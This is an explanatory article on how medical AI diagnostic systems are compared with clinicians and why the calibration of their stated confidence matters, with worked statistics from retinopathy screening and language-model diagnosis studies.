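# Comparing the success rates of medical AI with those of clinicians, and why the calibration of its stated confidence matters

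## Success rates, stated confidence and autonomy

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does part of a clinician's work, such as reading a scan or a photograph of the eye, naming a likely diagnosis, or recommending a treatment. Researchers usually judge such a system by its success rate, the share of cases it gets right, and often compare it with the success rate of doctors or nurses. A hospital can use the comparison to estimate how many mistakes to expect, but not to tell which patients they will affect. For that it needs a signal with each answer, usually the system's confidence, a number such as 90% that gives the probability that the answer is right. Whether that number is reliable matters a good deal when the system acts without a clinician checking its work.

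### Classifiers and language models

A classifier computes a number for each answer on a fixed list and picks from that list. Many classifiers are used to check photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) tested one on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. The classifier gives each photograph a value between 0 and 1 for every level of severity, and a cut-off then turns those values into a diagnosis.

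Sheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ORDER-DR*, set out the arithmetic for a similar system. It sorts photographs into five grades, from 0 (no retinopathy) to 4 (the most severe), and gives each grade a probability, with the five adding up to 1. Adding the probabilities for grades 2, 3 and 4 gives the risk that the patient has disease serious enough for a specialist. If the five probabilities are 0.50, 0.20, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, that risk is 0.30, so the system's stated confidence in an answer of "no serious disease" is 0.70.

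A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes its answer as text, and at each step it computes probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. Tang and Chen (2026) point out in *OmniMed-Jev* that the probability of a string of text is not directly the probability of the decision it expresses. For instance, "pneumonia" and "an infection of the lung" may express the same diagnosis, but the model splits its probability between the two wordings.

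Researchers often ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, told four language models to choose one of five diagnoses and give a confidence between 0% and 100%. They also put the same case to the model 20 times and counted how often the same answer came back, so 12 matching answers would count as 60%.

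### What the terms mean

The *success rate* is the share of cases in which a system's or clinician's answer matches the reference standard, the source that researchers treat as the truth. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of IDx-DR on people with diabetes in ordinary American primary care clinics, paid for by the system's manufacturer. For the reference standard, expert readers at a specialised centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes. Of the 819 people whose results the team could fully analyse, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. IDx-DR detected 173 of them and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 others, so it was right in 729 of 819 cases, a success rate of 89%.

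Medical papers tend to report two success rates instead of one, because missing a disease and raising a false alarm do different kinds of harm. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the system detects (here 173 of 198, or 87%), and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears (556 of 621, or 90%).

Even the split figures, sensitivity and specificity, can mislead a clinic about an individual result. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of AEYE-DS, a rival system whose maker employs some of the paper's authors. In the first trial, sensitivity was 93% and specificity 91%, so about 92% of participants were classified correctly. But only 60% of the positive verdicts were right, against 99% of the negative ones. Someone who knew only the 92% would trust a positive verdict far too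 much. Positive verdicts were less reliable because only about 12% of participants had the disease. Out of every 1,000 people like them, roughly 123 have it, and the system finds 114. It also raises a false alarm for about 76 of the 877 who don't have it, so 76 of its 190 positive verdicts are wrong.

*Stated confidence* is the probability that a system or person assigns to their own answer being right. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) used a public collection of skin photographs for which dermatologists had rated their confidence in each diagnosis from one to five. Three language models rated their confidence on the same scale.

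*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and success rate, so that about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. It is a property of a group of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong. A system or person is overconfident when their stated confidence in a group of answers is higher than their success rate on them. Calibration also applies to forecasts of illness, where the number is a patient's risk instead of confidence in a diagnosis. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two formulas that British doctors have used to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In data on 2 million patients, QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham gave risks that were too high. If doctors treat everyone whose estimated risk reaches 20%, they will treat 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 using QRISK2-2011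 and 206 using NICE Framingham.

*Discrimination* is how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its numerical values. For a risk formula, it is how well the score separates patients who fall ill from those who do not. Researchers commonly measure it on a scale where 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect separation. The two heart formulas have almost the same discrimination, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, even though NICE Framingham would send nearly twice as many men for treatment. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery, notes that a model can rank patients perfectly by their risk of dying and still overestimate the risk for every one of them.

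A model with a higher success rate can also have worse discrimination. In the ultrasound study by Han and colleagues, the most accurate model, Gemini-3-Pro, was right on 70 of 94 quiz cases, but its stated confidence scored 0.53 for discrimination, close to chance. GPT-5 was right on only 63 cases but scored 0.72. With 94 cases, the margins of error are wide and overlap slightly. Still, agreement across repeated runs tracked Gemini's errors better than its stated confidence did. When Han and colleagues replaced the stated number with the share of 20 runs that agreed, the score rose to 0.79.

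*Referral* means passing a case to a clinician instead of acting on the system's answer, and *coverage* is the share of cases the system keeps. (Eye specialists use "referable" in another sense, for disease that needs a specialist however sure the system may be.) In the Thai study, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues found that the classifier's specificity fell well below that of the human graders on photographs where its highest value was below 0.7. A screening programme could therefore keep the classifier's verdict at 0.7 and above and refer the remaining photographs to a person.

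*Autonomy* is permission for a system to act on individual cases without a clinician reviewing each one. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR for use without a clinician interpreting the images, which Abràmoff and colleagues describe as a first in any field of medicine. Accounts differ on how much the word covers. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* says that the system makes the medical diagnosis without human oversight. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* says that no physician reviews the images at the point of care, but that the result is used to select people to see a specialist and is not a final diagnosis.

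The modest description fits the positive results, because an eye specialist will examine those patients anyway. It fits the negative results less well, because appropriate care for a patient without significant disease is another test in 12 months. In ordinary use, patients like the 25 whose retinopathy IDx-DR missed in the trial might therefore wait a year for another test.

### Three systems with the same success rate

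Tang and Chen open their paper with two imaginary models that are wrong equally often, but only one lowers its confidence when it is about to be wrong. The success rate leaves out this difference, which is easier to see with numbers. For example, three systems might each diagnose the same 100 patients and be right on 90 of them.

| System | Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
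| A | 90% | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| B | 99% | 80 | 79 | 1 |
| B | 55% | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| C | 99% | 100 | 90 | 10 |

The three systems have the same success rate. Suppose that the clinic has enough staff to review 20 of the 100 cases, and that the reviewers correct every mistake they see. With System B, they review the 20 cases at 55% confidence, which contain nine of the ten errors, so one wrong diagnosis gets through. System A and System C each give every case the same confidence, so the staff might as well choose 20 cases at random. Those cases will contain two of the ten errors on average, so eight patients will leave with a wrong diagnosis instead of one.

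System C is also overconfident. Its stated confidence of 99% implies one error in 100 cases, but it made ten. A clinic that trusted this figure would see little reason to review any of the system's answers. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a paper on medical models that answer questions about images, warns of a worse case, in which a model expresses 90% confidence but is right less than half the time. Overconfidence is not limited to medical models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that language models expressed similar confidence in their right and wrong answers, and that they expressed more confidence in an answer when it was their own than when it came from the user.

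The three language models that Dolphin and Knowles tested on skin photographs come close to System C. Across 318 cases, each model's average confidence in its first-choice diagnosis was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of five, with little variation from one case to the next. This confidence was barely related to the dermatologists' own, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.18, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It was also too high. When the best model gave a diagnosis five out of five, at least one of the three dermatologists had listed that diagnosis 67% of the time. For the worst model, the figure was 47%. These percentages are not true error rates, because they measure agreement with dermatologists who often disagreed among themselves, and the models tested were inexpensive ones. These limits do less to explain why the models' confidence varied so little. A clinic that referred only low-confidence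 cases would have had almost no way to identify the ones the dermatologists found hard.

System A is well calibrated, because it attaches 90% to every answer and 90% of its answers are right. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) gives a simpler example, a program that outputs 0.5 for every picture in a set that is half dogs and half cats. The program is calibrated but of very little use. *CALIBER* (2026) makes the same point about language models. A model that attached its average success rate to every answer could look well calibrated while giving no information about which answers were likely to be wrong. A hospital that checked only System A's calibration would still not know which cases to refer.

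Calibration matters even when a system discriminates well between right and wrong answers. If System B stated 99.9% confidence where it used to state 99%, and 99% where it used to state 55%, its errors would be in the same 20 cases and its ranking would be as good as before, but a clinic that reviews every answer below 90% would now review nothing. A clinic with records of how past cases turned out could find the right threshold itself. Without such records, it has to read the stated confidence as a probability, which requires calibration. Calibration alone is not sufficient, however, because the confidence must also differ between right and wrong answers.

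The table includes the correct answers. When a new patient arrives, a clinic has only the system's verdict and, with some systems, a number stating its confidence. A good record on earlier patients is evidence that this confidence is reliable, but it may not carry over to the next group. Sheng and colleagues measured the typical gap between their system's risk scores and the observed frequency of disease. It was about 5 percentage points on photographs from the collection they had used to develop the system, and 16 points on photographs from a different collection.

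The other question is what would justify autonomy. A success rate equal to a clinician's is not enough on its own, since Systems A, B and C would either all pass that test or all fail it. Autonomy also need not cover every case. A clinic might let System B act on the 80 cases where its stated confidence is 99% and keep a clinician for the other 20, if the clinic had good grounds for believing the 99% and its patients could accept one missed diagnosis in 80.

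## How a system's success rate is compared with that of clinicians

To compare a system with clinicians, researchers have to choose the cases, decide what counts as the right answer, recruit the clinicians, control what information each side sees, mark the answers and estimate how much of the difference could be due to chance. Any of these steps can shift the result by several percentage points, and some can reverse it.

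Two reviews of an older generation of software found that many comparisons with clinicians were weak. In 2019, Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues examined 82 studies for *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases from medical imaging*. Only 14 had tested software and clinicians on the same images, taken from outside the data used to develop the software. In 2020, Myura Nagendran and colleagues reported in *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* that the median number of experts in the comparison group was four.

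Four recent studies have more careful designs, although some still rely on very few clinicians.

The first took place at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the records of 76 emergency patients to o1, an OpenAI language model from 2024, and to two physicians. Each listed possible diagnoses at triage (when a nurse decides how urgently the patient needs a doctor), after the emergency doctor's examination, and on admission to a ward or intensive care.

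MIRA, which a team in Dresden and Heidelberg described in *Nature* in June 2026, works inside a simulated hospital record system. It questions a simulated patient, orders tests, makes a diagnosis and writes a treatment plan. The team tested it on 574 emergency cases and had physicians work through 311 of them.

Google's AMIE manages a patient over several visits by text chat. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin et al., 2025) compared it with 21 primary care physicians on 100 scenarios played by actors. *Nature* published the study alongside the MIRA paper.

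Microsoft's MAI-DxO simulates a panel of doctors who decide together which question to ask or which test to order next. The preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) tested it on published cases known for being difficult.

| System | Cases | Clinicians | System's result | Clinicians' result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 76 emergency patients, at triage | 2 internists | 67% | 55% and 50% |
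| MIRA | 311 emergency cases | Specialists; a mixed group | 88% | 78%; 71% |
| AMIE | 100 acted scenarios, first visit | 21 primary care physicians | 95% of plans appropriate | 72% of plans appropriate |
| MAI-DxO | Published diagnostic puzzles | 21 generalists | 80% | 20% |

The percentages in different rows are not comparable, because each study used a different test. All four systems also run on language models that their makers have since replaced, so the table is a poor guide to how current models would score.

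### Choosing the cases

The choice of cases accounts for much of MAI-DxO's lead of 60 percentage points. They come from a long-running series in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which an expert works through a patient's illness in front of colleagues. Editors pick these patients because their illnesses are rare or misleading, and a generalist may go a whole career without seeing most of them. Every patient in the series also has a condition worth writing about, so a test made of these cases can't show how often a system would wrongly diagnose a serious disease in someone who has a cold.

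MIRA's cases were real emergency patients, but the team restricted them to eight groups of diseases. The overall success rate also depends on how common each disease is among the patients. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* gives success rates of 98.6% for appendicitis and 72.4% for pneumonia. If a hospital's patients were 80% appendicitis and 20% pneumonia, a system with those rates would be right on about 93% of them. If the proportions were reversed, the same system would be right on about 78%.

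Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) avoided hand-picking patients by drawing 80 at random from a two-week period, according to their preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. (The journal version drops "superhuman" from the title and reports slightly fewer patients and slightly different percentages.) But they drew only from patients admitted to general medicine or intensive care. Most people who visit an emergency department go home the same day, and the study has no data on the main question for them, which is whether it is safe to leave.

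Researchers can also choose cases on which language models do badly. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* describes questions that a model gets wrong if it follows the usual pattern when a detail of the case rules that pattern out. Five physicians averaged 66% on these questions, and the four best models scored between 48% and 52%. One of those four was o1, the model that outscored both physicians in Boston. Neither set of cases is the definitive test of o1, and a hospital would want to know which set is more like the cases it sees.

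Even within one speciality, clinicians can do better on some tasks and models on others. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* tested six physicians and several models on 210 reports covering seven tasks. At finding basic errors in a report, the physicians averaged 67% and the two groups of models 42% and 43%. The models scored higher than the physicians at assessing the response to treatment and recommending follow-up. An average across all seven tasks would depend mostly on how many tasks of each kind the researchers included.

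The answers may also have been in a language model's training data. The *New England Journal* cases are public, and MIMIC-IV, the collection of hospital records that supplied MIRA's cases, is available to researchers who register. The Decoder reports that MIRA's developers could not rule out that their underlying models had been trained on those records. If they had, the measured success rate would be closer to an upper limit than to a realistic estimate.

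Brodeur and colleagues looked for this effect in a separate experiment on 143 of the journal's cases. An early version of o1, called o1-preview, listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the cases from before its training data ended (87 of 109) and 73.5% of the later ones (25 of 34), which was not a significant difference. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* quotes Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, who thinks this result makes contamination unlikely but does not rule it out. With so few later cases, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +23 percentage points, so the data are consistent with either no benefit from memory or a large one. The emergency records are less exposed to this problem because they were not published teaching cases.

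### Deciding what the right answer is

For some diseases, a laboratory test can confirm the diagnosis. A biopsy, for example, usually shows whether cancer cells are present. Diagnoses are harder to confirm in emergency patients, because a person may arrive with three illnesses and leave without a firm explanation for the symptom that brought them in.

For the Boston patients, two internists read each patient's entire record, including later visits. This gave them far more information than o1 or the physicians had at triage, as a reference standard requires. They each wrote down a final diagnosis independently, then met to settle their disagreements. For MIRA, the team used the diagnoses documented in the hospital records. This takes less work and is practical for hundreds of cases, but it assumes that the doctors who cared for those patients diagnosed them correctly.

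There is often no single right treatment plan for a patient, so Palepu and colleagues asked specialists to rate the plans that AMIE and the physicians produced. They based the scenarios on British clinical guidelines, which suits AMIE because it searches a library of 627 guideline documents before it writes a plan. This isn't unfair, since doctors are supposed to follow guidelines too, but a patient whose problems no guideline covers would be a harder test. The Decoder quotes Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics at the University of Edinburgh, who attributes many of AMIE's advantages to the "precision and completeness of plans" and sees fewer "clear differences in clinical correctness".

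The researchers also have to decide how close an answer must come. Brodeur and colleagues scored each list of diagnoses from 0 to 5, where 5 means that the list contains the exact diagnosis and 4 that it contains something very close. On the 143 journal cases, the same set of answers from o1-preview produced three quite different success rates:

| What counts as right | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The first diagnosis on the list is correct | 52% |
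| The correct diagnosis is anywhere on the list | 78% |
| The list contains the correct diagnosis, or one that is very close or potentially helpful | 98% |

The 67% at triage is the share of patients for whom o1's list of up to five diagnoses contained the right one or something very close, which is a fairly generous rule. News reports and some experts shortened this to "identified the correct diagnosis", which suggests a single answer. Checking a system's stated 80% confidence in one diagnosis requires a success rate for single diagnoses, not for lists of up to five.

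Experts disagree about whether an answer matches the final diagnosis, even when that diagnosis is fixed. The two internists who marked the Boston lists gave the same score 496 times out of 911 (54%). They settled their disagreements by discussion, and some were presumably small, such as a 4 against a 5.

Researchers often summarise agreement with a statistic called kappa, which allows for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

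kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the emergency lists it was 0.51, which the authors call moderate. Kappa can be low even when agreement is high. In another experiment, two physicians judged the tests that o1-preview suggested and agreed on 87% of them, but kappa was only 0.26 because nearly every suggestion got the top mark. If two people each give the top mark to 90% of answers at random, they will agree about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement of 87% is only slightly better than that, so kappa would be about 0.28.

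Errors in the reference standard limit the success rate that any study can measure. Suppose the question is whether a patient has a disease, and the reference standard is wrong for 10% of patients. A perfect system would score 90%, because the researchers would mark it wrong whenever the reference was wrong. A system that is right 95% of the time would score 86% if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the reference, because it agrees with the reference when both are right (0.95 × 0.90) and when both are wrong (0.05 × 0.10). Under the same assumption, a system that is right 85% of the time would score 78%. The study would therefore measure a gap of 8 points between the two systems, when the true gap is 10.

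A study can also overstate a system's success rate, because it counts the system's mistakes as successes when the reference standard contains the same mistakes. A system that had learned a hospital's habit of diagnosing pneumonia in every patient with a cough and a fever would score well against that hospital's records. A measured success rate of 98% is therefore suspect when the experts who set the standard agree with one another 90% of the time.

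### Choosing the clinicians

The two physicians in the Boston experiment were internists, who look after adults on hospital wards. Kristen Panthagani, a doctor training in emergency medicine, objects in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (You Can Know Things) to headlines about AI beating emergency doctors, because the study did not test any. She points out that o1 clearly led at triage and after the emergency doctor's examination, but that the lead disappeared at admission, where internists do their normal work.

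| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Her explanation fits Physician 1, whose gap with o1 fell from 12 percentage points to 3. It fits Physician 2 less well, because that physician was still 12 points behind at admission, although Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences only at the first two stages. The gap may also have narrowed because the record contains test results and other doctors' opinions by admission, which makes the diagnosis easier for everyone. Only a study with emergency doctors could distinguish between these two explanations.

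Panthagani also objects that the task penalizes a sensible habit of emergency doctors. When a patient has chest pain, they list a heart attack before heartburn, even if heartburn is more likely, because missing a heart attack could kill the patient. With only five places on the list, this lowers their score. She would prefer to measure how often a system misses deadly conditions. Brodeur and colleagues did something similar with a set of teaching cases, measuring how many of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss were included. In the median case, o1-preview included 92% of them, which was not significantly better than the physicians or GPT-4, an older model. Its large advantage in general accuracy did not appear on this measure, although with only 18 cases it would have been hard to detect.

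The result also depends on how senior the clinicians are. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* compared three language models with two physicians on questions about prenatal diagnosis. The attending physician, a fully trained doctor in mid-career, scored 80%, below all three models. The more senior chief physician did better than the attending and beat the models on questions that required reasoning. If the study had tested only the attending, it would have reported that AI outperformed doctors. In the MIRA study, the system led the experienced specialists by 10 points and the mixed group of residents and specialists by 17.

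Some researchers compare a system with clinicians without recruiting any. *Comparative analysis of multimodal large language models GPT-4o and o1 versus clinicians* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 1,426 quiz questions from Medscape, a website for health professionals, and took the most popular answer among its respondents as the human result. This solves the problem of small groups, but it compares the system with a majority vote, whereas patients normally see one doctor. A majority is usually right more often than its individual members. For example, if three doctors are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority vote on a yes-or-no question is right 78% of the time.

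### Giving both sides the same information

The MAI-DxO comparison shows how rules about information can handicap one side. The test, SDBench, starts with a short description of the patient. The doctor or system then questions a program called the Gatekeeper, which holds the full case, and orders tests from it, each at a realistic cost. If someone orders a test that the original article never mentioned, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* argues that this step-by-step format is closer to practice than handing over the whole case at once.

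But the researchers barred the physicians from using search engines, language models and other online medical sources, because a search for an unusual set of symptoms could bring up the published case with its answer. In practice, a generalist with a baffling patient looks things up or calls a specialist. The 20% is the success rate of doctors working from memory on illnesses outside their usual practice, so although it is a fair measure of what they remember, it is a poor measure of what would happen to the patient.

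MIRA's developers compared it with physicians on more equal terms. According to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026), both used the same toolkit, with eleven instruments and more than 85,000 possible actions, and both questioned a virtual patient that drew its replies from the real patient's record. But the physicians normally work in German emergency departments, and here they had to treat American patients through an unfamiliar program, without seeing or touching them. The virtual patient's replies may also have been more orderly than those of a frightened person in pain, which would make the task easier for both the system and the physicians.

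Text alone leaves out much of what a doctor uses. Adam Rodman, a senior author on the Boston study, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that language models are good at combining information a physician has already gathered. He does not think they are good at the rest of the job, such as examining the patient or hearing hesitation in a voice. When o1 reached 72% at the second stage of the Boston experiment, it had the emergency doctor's notes on the examination and on what the doctor thought was going on. The comparison with the two internists is fair because they read the same notes, but nobody should expect o1 to reach the same figure alone with a patient.

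A comparison can also give clinicians the advantage. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE interviewed real patients before their appointments at a primary care clinic. The physicians then saw the patients and could also read AMIE's conversation and summary. AMIE's and the physicians' management plans were similar in safety and appropriateness. Because the physicians had more information, this is a better result for AMIE than it would be if both had had the same information. The study doesn't show how the physicians would have done without AMIE's summary.

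### Marking the answers blind

An expert who knows a machine wrote an answer may grade it too harshly or too generously. Removing the author's name isn't enough to prevent this, because language models write longer and tidier answers than busy doctors do.

Brodeur and colleagues dealt with this by reducing each answer to a plain ranked list of no more than five diseases. A program extracted the disease names, a language model spelled out abbreviations, so that "PE" became "pulmonary embolism", and the program then assembled the list. An emergency doctor compared 100 of these lists with the originals and found one mistake. The markers also had to guess whether each list came from a human or an AI, but could answer "can't tell".

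The authors report that blinding worked. One marker correctly guessed the source of 15.2% of the lists and answered "can't tell" for 83.6%, while the other's figures were 3.1% and 94.4%. If these are shares of all the lists, as they appear to be, the first marker guessed on only 16.4% of them but was right more than nine times in ten. The source of some lists was evidently still recognizable. This probably had little effect on the result, since that marker could not tell for five lists out of six, but other studies that report successful blinding in a single sentence may have had the same problem.

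The source of a conversation or a treatment plan is harder to disguise. In the AMIE study, each actor went through a scenario once with AMIE and once with a physician, in random order and without being told which was which. Both used text chat, which hid the most obvious difference. A plan with exact doses and references might still look machine-written, but those details also earn it a high mark for precision, so removing them would have removed part of what the researchers wanted to measure.

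### How much could be luck

A success rate from 76 patients is an estimate of what the system would do with many more patients like them. The usual 95% interval comes from this formula, where p is the success rate and n the number of cases:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At triage, o1 was right on 51 of 76 cases, or 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 78%. Physician 1 was right on 42 of the 76, or 55%, with an interval of about 44% to 66%. MIRA's success rate of 87.8% comes from 311 cases, so its interval is narrower, at about 84% to 91%.

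The intervals for o1 and Physician 1 overlap, but that doesn't settle whether o1 was better. Both saw the same patients, so the comparison should be made case by case. Cases that both got right, or both got wrong, are no help in telling them apart. The evidence lies in the cases where only one was right. The published percentages are compatible with either of these two invented breakdowns:

| | Breakdown 1 | Breakdown 2 |
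|---|---|---|
| Both right | 41 | 28 |
| Only o1 right | 10 | 23 |
| Only Physician 1 right | 1 | 14 |
| Both wrong | 24 | 11 |

In both columns, o1 is right on 51 cases and the physician on 42. If they were equally good, each case that only one of them got right would be like a coin toss. In Breakdown 1, o1 is right on 10 of the 11 such cases. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen by luck about 1% of the time. In Breakdown 2, o1 is right on 23 of the 37 such cases, and a split at least that uneven would happen by luck about 19% of the time. The 95% interval for o1's lead is about 4 to 20 percentage points in Breakdown 1 and −4 to 27 in Breakdown 2.

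Statisticians call this paired analysis, and the coin-toss version is McNemar's test. Brodeur and colleagues used that test to compare o1-preview with GPT-4 on 70 of the journal cases, where o1-preview listed the exact or a very close diagnosis in 89% and GPT-4 in 73%. Researchers who ignore the pairing usually lose information, because patients who are hard for one side tend to be hard for the other. A paired analysis removes that shared difficulty from the comparison.

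The calculations so far treat the patients as a sample and the clinicians as fixed, so they can show only that o1 did better than two particular internists. To draw conclusions about internists in general, researchers have to treat the clinicians as a sample too, and clinicians differ a great deal.

*Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions* compares models with four gastroenterologists who answered the same exam questions and scored between 38% and 69%, with an average of 51%. The 95% interval for that average is wide, from 27% to 74%, because the four scores vary a lot, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. Dividing by the square root of 4 gives a standard error of 7.4, and with only four people the multiplier is 3.18 instead of 1.96. The best model scored 84%, which is above the interval, so the result still supports the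 conclusion that it outperformed the gastroenterologists' average. A lead of only 10 points would have fallen inside the interval and would not have supported that conclusion.

The two Boston internists' triage scores average 53%, and the same calculation gives a 95% interval of 19% to 86%. The lower end is implausibly low for the average internist's success rate. The interval is this wide because two people are too few to measure how much internists vary.

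More patients don't solve this. Suppose that individual doctors differ with a standard deviation of 15 points, and that four of them each diagnose the same 311 patients. To a good approximation, the two sources of error combine like this:

standard error = √(15²/number of doctors + 45²/number of patients)

Here 45 is roughly the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong result, in percentage points. With 4 doctors and 311 patients, the standard error is about 7.9 points. Having ten times as many patients reduces it to 7.5, while doubling the number of doctors instead reduces it to 5.9. Radiologists call this design a multi-reader, multi-case study and analyze the results with statistical models that also allow for particular doctors being good at particular cases.

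MIRA's lead of about 10 points across the 311 cases is too large to put down to luck if the comparison is only with the four specialists who took part. But a different four might have scored several points better or worse. AMIE's study is stronger in this respect because it used 21 physicians, who handled about five scenarios each.

In a smaller experiment, Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview's results on six diagnostic cases with results from an earlier trial of 50 physicians. The median score was 97% for o1-preview and 74% for physicians with ordinary reference sources. Using a statistical model that allowed for differences between cases and between people, they estimated o1-preview's lead at 20 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 41, so six cases were too few to rule out a tie.

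### Showing that a system is no worse

If a system is cheaper than clinicians, or available where there are no doctors, its developer may only need to show that it is about as good as they are. Finding no significant difference in a study is not enough to show this, because a small study can miss even a large difference.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases, half with GPT-4 and half without. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. The estimated difference was 2 points in favour of GPT-4, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8. The review concludes that the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, so it is not evidence that the two ways of working are equivalent.

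In a non-inferiority test, researchers decide in advance how much worse a new method can be than the old one and still be acceptable. This limit is called the margin. They then calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the two methods, and call the new method non-inferior only if the entire interval rules out a difference worse than the margin.

With the interval from −4 to 8, the system would have been judged non-inferior at a margin of 5 points, because the worst plausible result is a loss of 4 points. With a margin of 3 points, it would have failed on the same data. Researchers therefore have to choose the margin before they see the results, and they should justify it by what patients stand to lose. A loss of 5 percentage points means 50 more wrong diagnoses in every 1,000 patients, which might be tolerable for a mild rash but not for suspected meningitis.

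A study needs more patients to show non-inferiority with a smaller margin. If a system and a group of clinicians are both right 85% of the time, and each side diagnoses a separate set of patients, the study needs about 800 patients per side to have an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority with a margin of 5 percentage points. Having both diagnose the same patients can reduce that number, but 76 patients would still be far too few.

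Palepu and colleagues found AMIE non-inferior to the primary care physicians in managing disease, based on specialists' ratings. The specialists rated plans for acted scenarios, so the result applies to patients only as far as those ratings do. It also depends on the conditions the doctors worked under, because a system can be non-inferior to doctors working by text chat without their usual tools and still be worse than the same doctors in their own clinic. The Decoder reports that AMIE's developers consider it "not ready for real-world translation".

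### Whether the studies recorded confidence

The headline results from these four studies are success rates and checks on the safety of decisions for MIRA, specialists' ratings for AMIE, and accuracy and the cost of tests for MAI-DxO. None of these results measures calibration.

Brodeur and colleagues come closest to testing a model's stated confidence. In one experiment, o1-preview estimated the probability of disease in five primary care cases before and after a test result, and they compared its estimates with those of 553 clinicians. But these estimates describe the patients' risk of disease, not o1's confidence in its own diagnoses. For the emergency patients, they remark that both of the models they tested "displayed considerable uncertainty". The ranked lists of diagnoses don't show how much more likely o1 rated its first diagnosis than its second.

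In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Wei Xing, a mathematician at the University of Sheffield, accepts that o1's lead at triage was real but criticizes the study for not analyzing where the model fails or for which patients. The 25 patients whose diagnosis o1's list missed at triage might have been mostly elderly people, people who don't speak English or people with unusual symptoms.

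## How calibration is measured

To measure calibration, researchers need to know how confident the system was in each answer and whether the answer was right. They can choose from several measures, which can disagree. In the first section's imaginary example, System A always states 90% confidence, while System B states 99% on 80 cases (79 right) and 55% on the other 20 (11 right). System A scores slightly better than System B on one very popular measure but much worse on another.

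### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram, which clinical researchers usually call a calibration plot, plots success rate against stated confidence. The researcher groups the answers by confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and plots each group as a point, with its average confidence on the horizontal axis and its success rate on the vertical axis. If the system is well calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal, where the two are equal. A point below the diagonal means overconfidence, and a point above it means the system was right more often than its confidence implied.

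System A has a single point, exactly on the diagonal at 90%. System C's single point lies 9 percentage points below the diagonal, because its stated confidence is 99% and its success rate is 90%. System B has a point on the diagonal at 55% and another just below it at 99%, where the success rate is 98.75%. The first of these points represents 20 answers and the second 80, but the plain graph doesn't show this. *Calibrate* (2022), a paper about exploring a model's probabilities, mentions larger markers for larger groups and confidence intervals around each point as remedies.

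*On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) credits the diagram to a 1977 paper by Murphy and Winkler, but weather forecasters had already made the same comparison in tables. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) includes one for 85 forecasts of rain. It rained 7% of the time when the forecast probability was below 20%, and only half the time when the probability was 80% or more. The forecasters could tell wet periods from dry ones, but their high probabilities were much too high.

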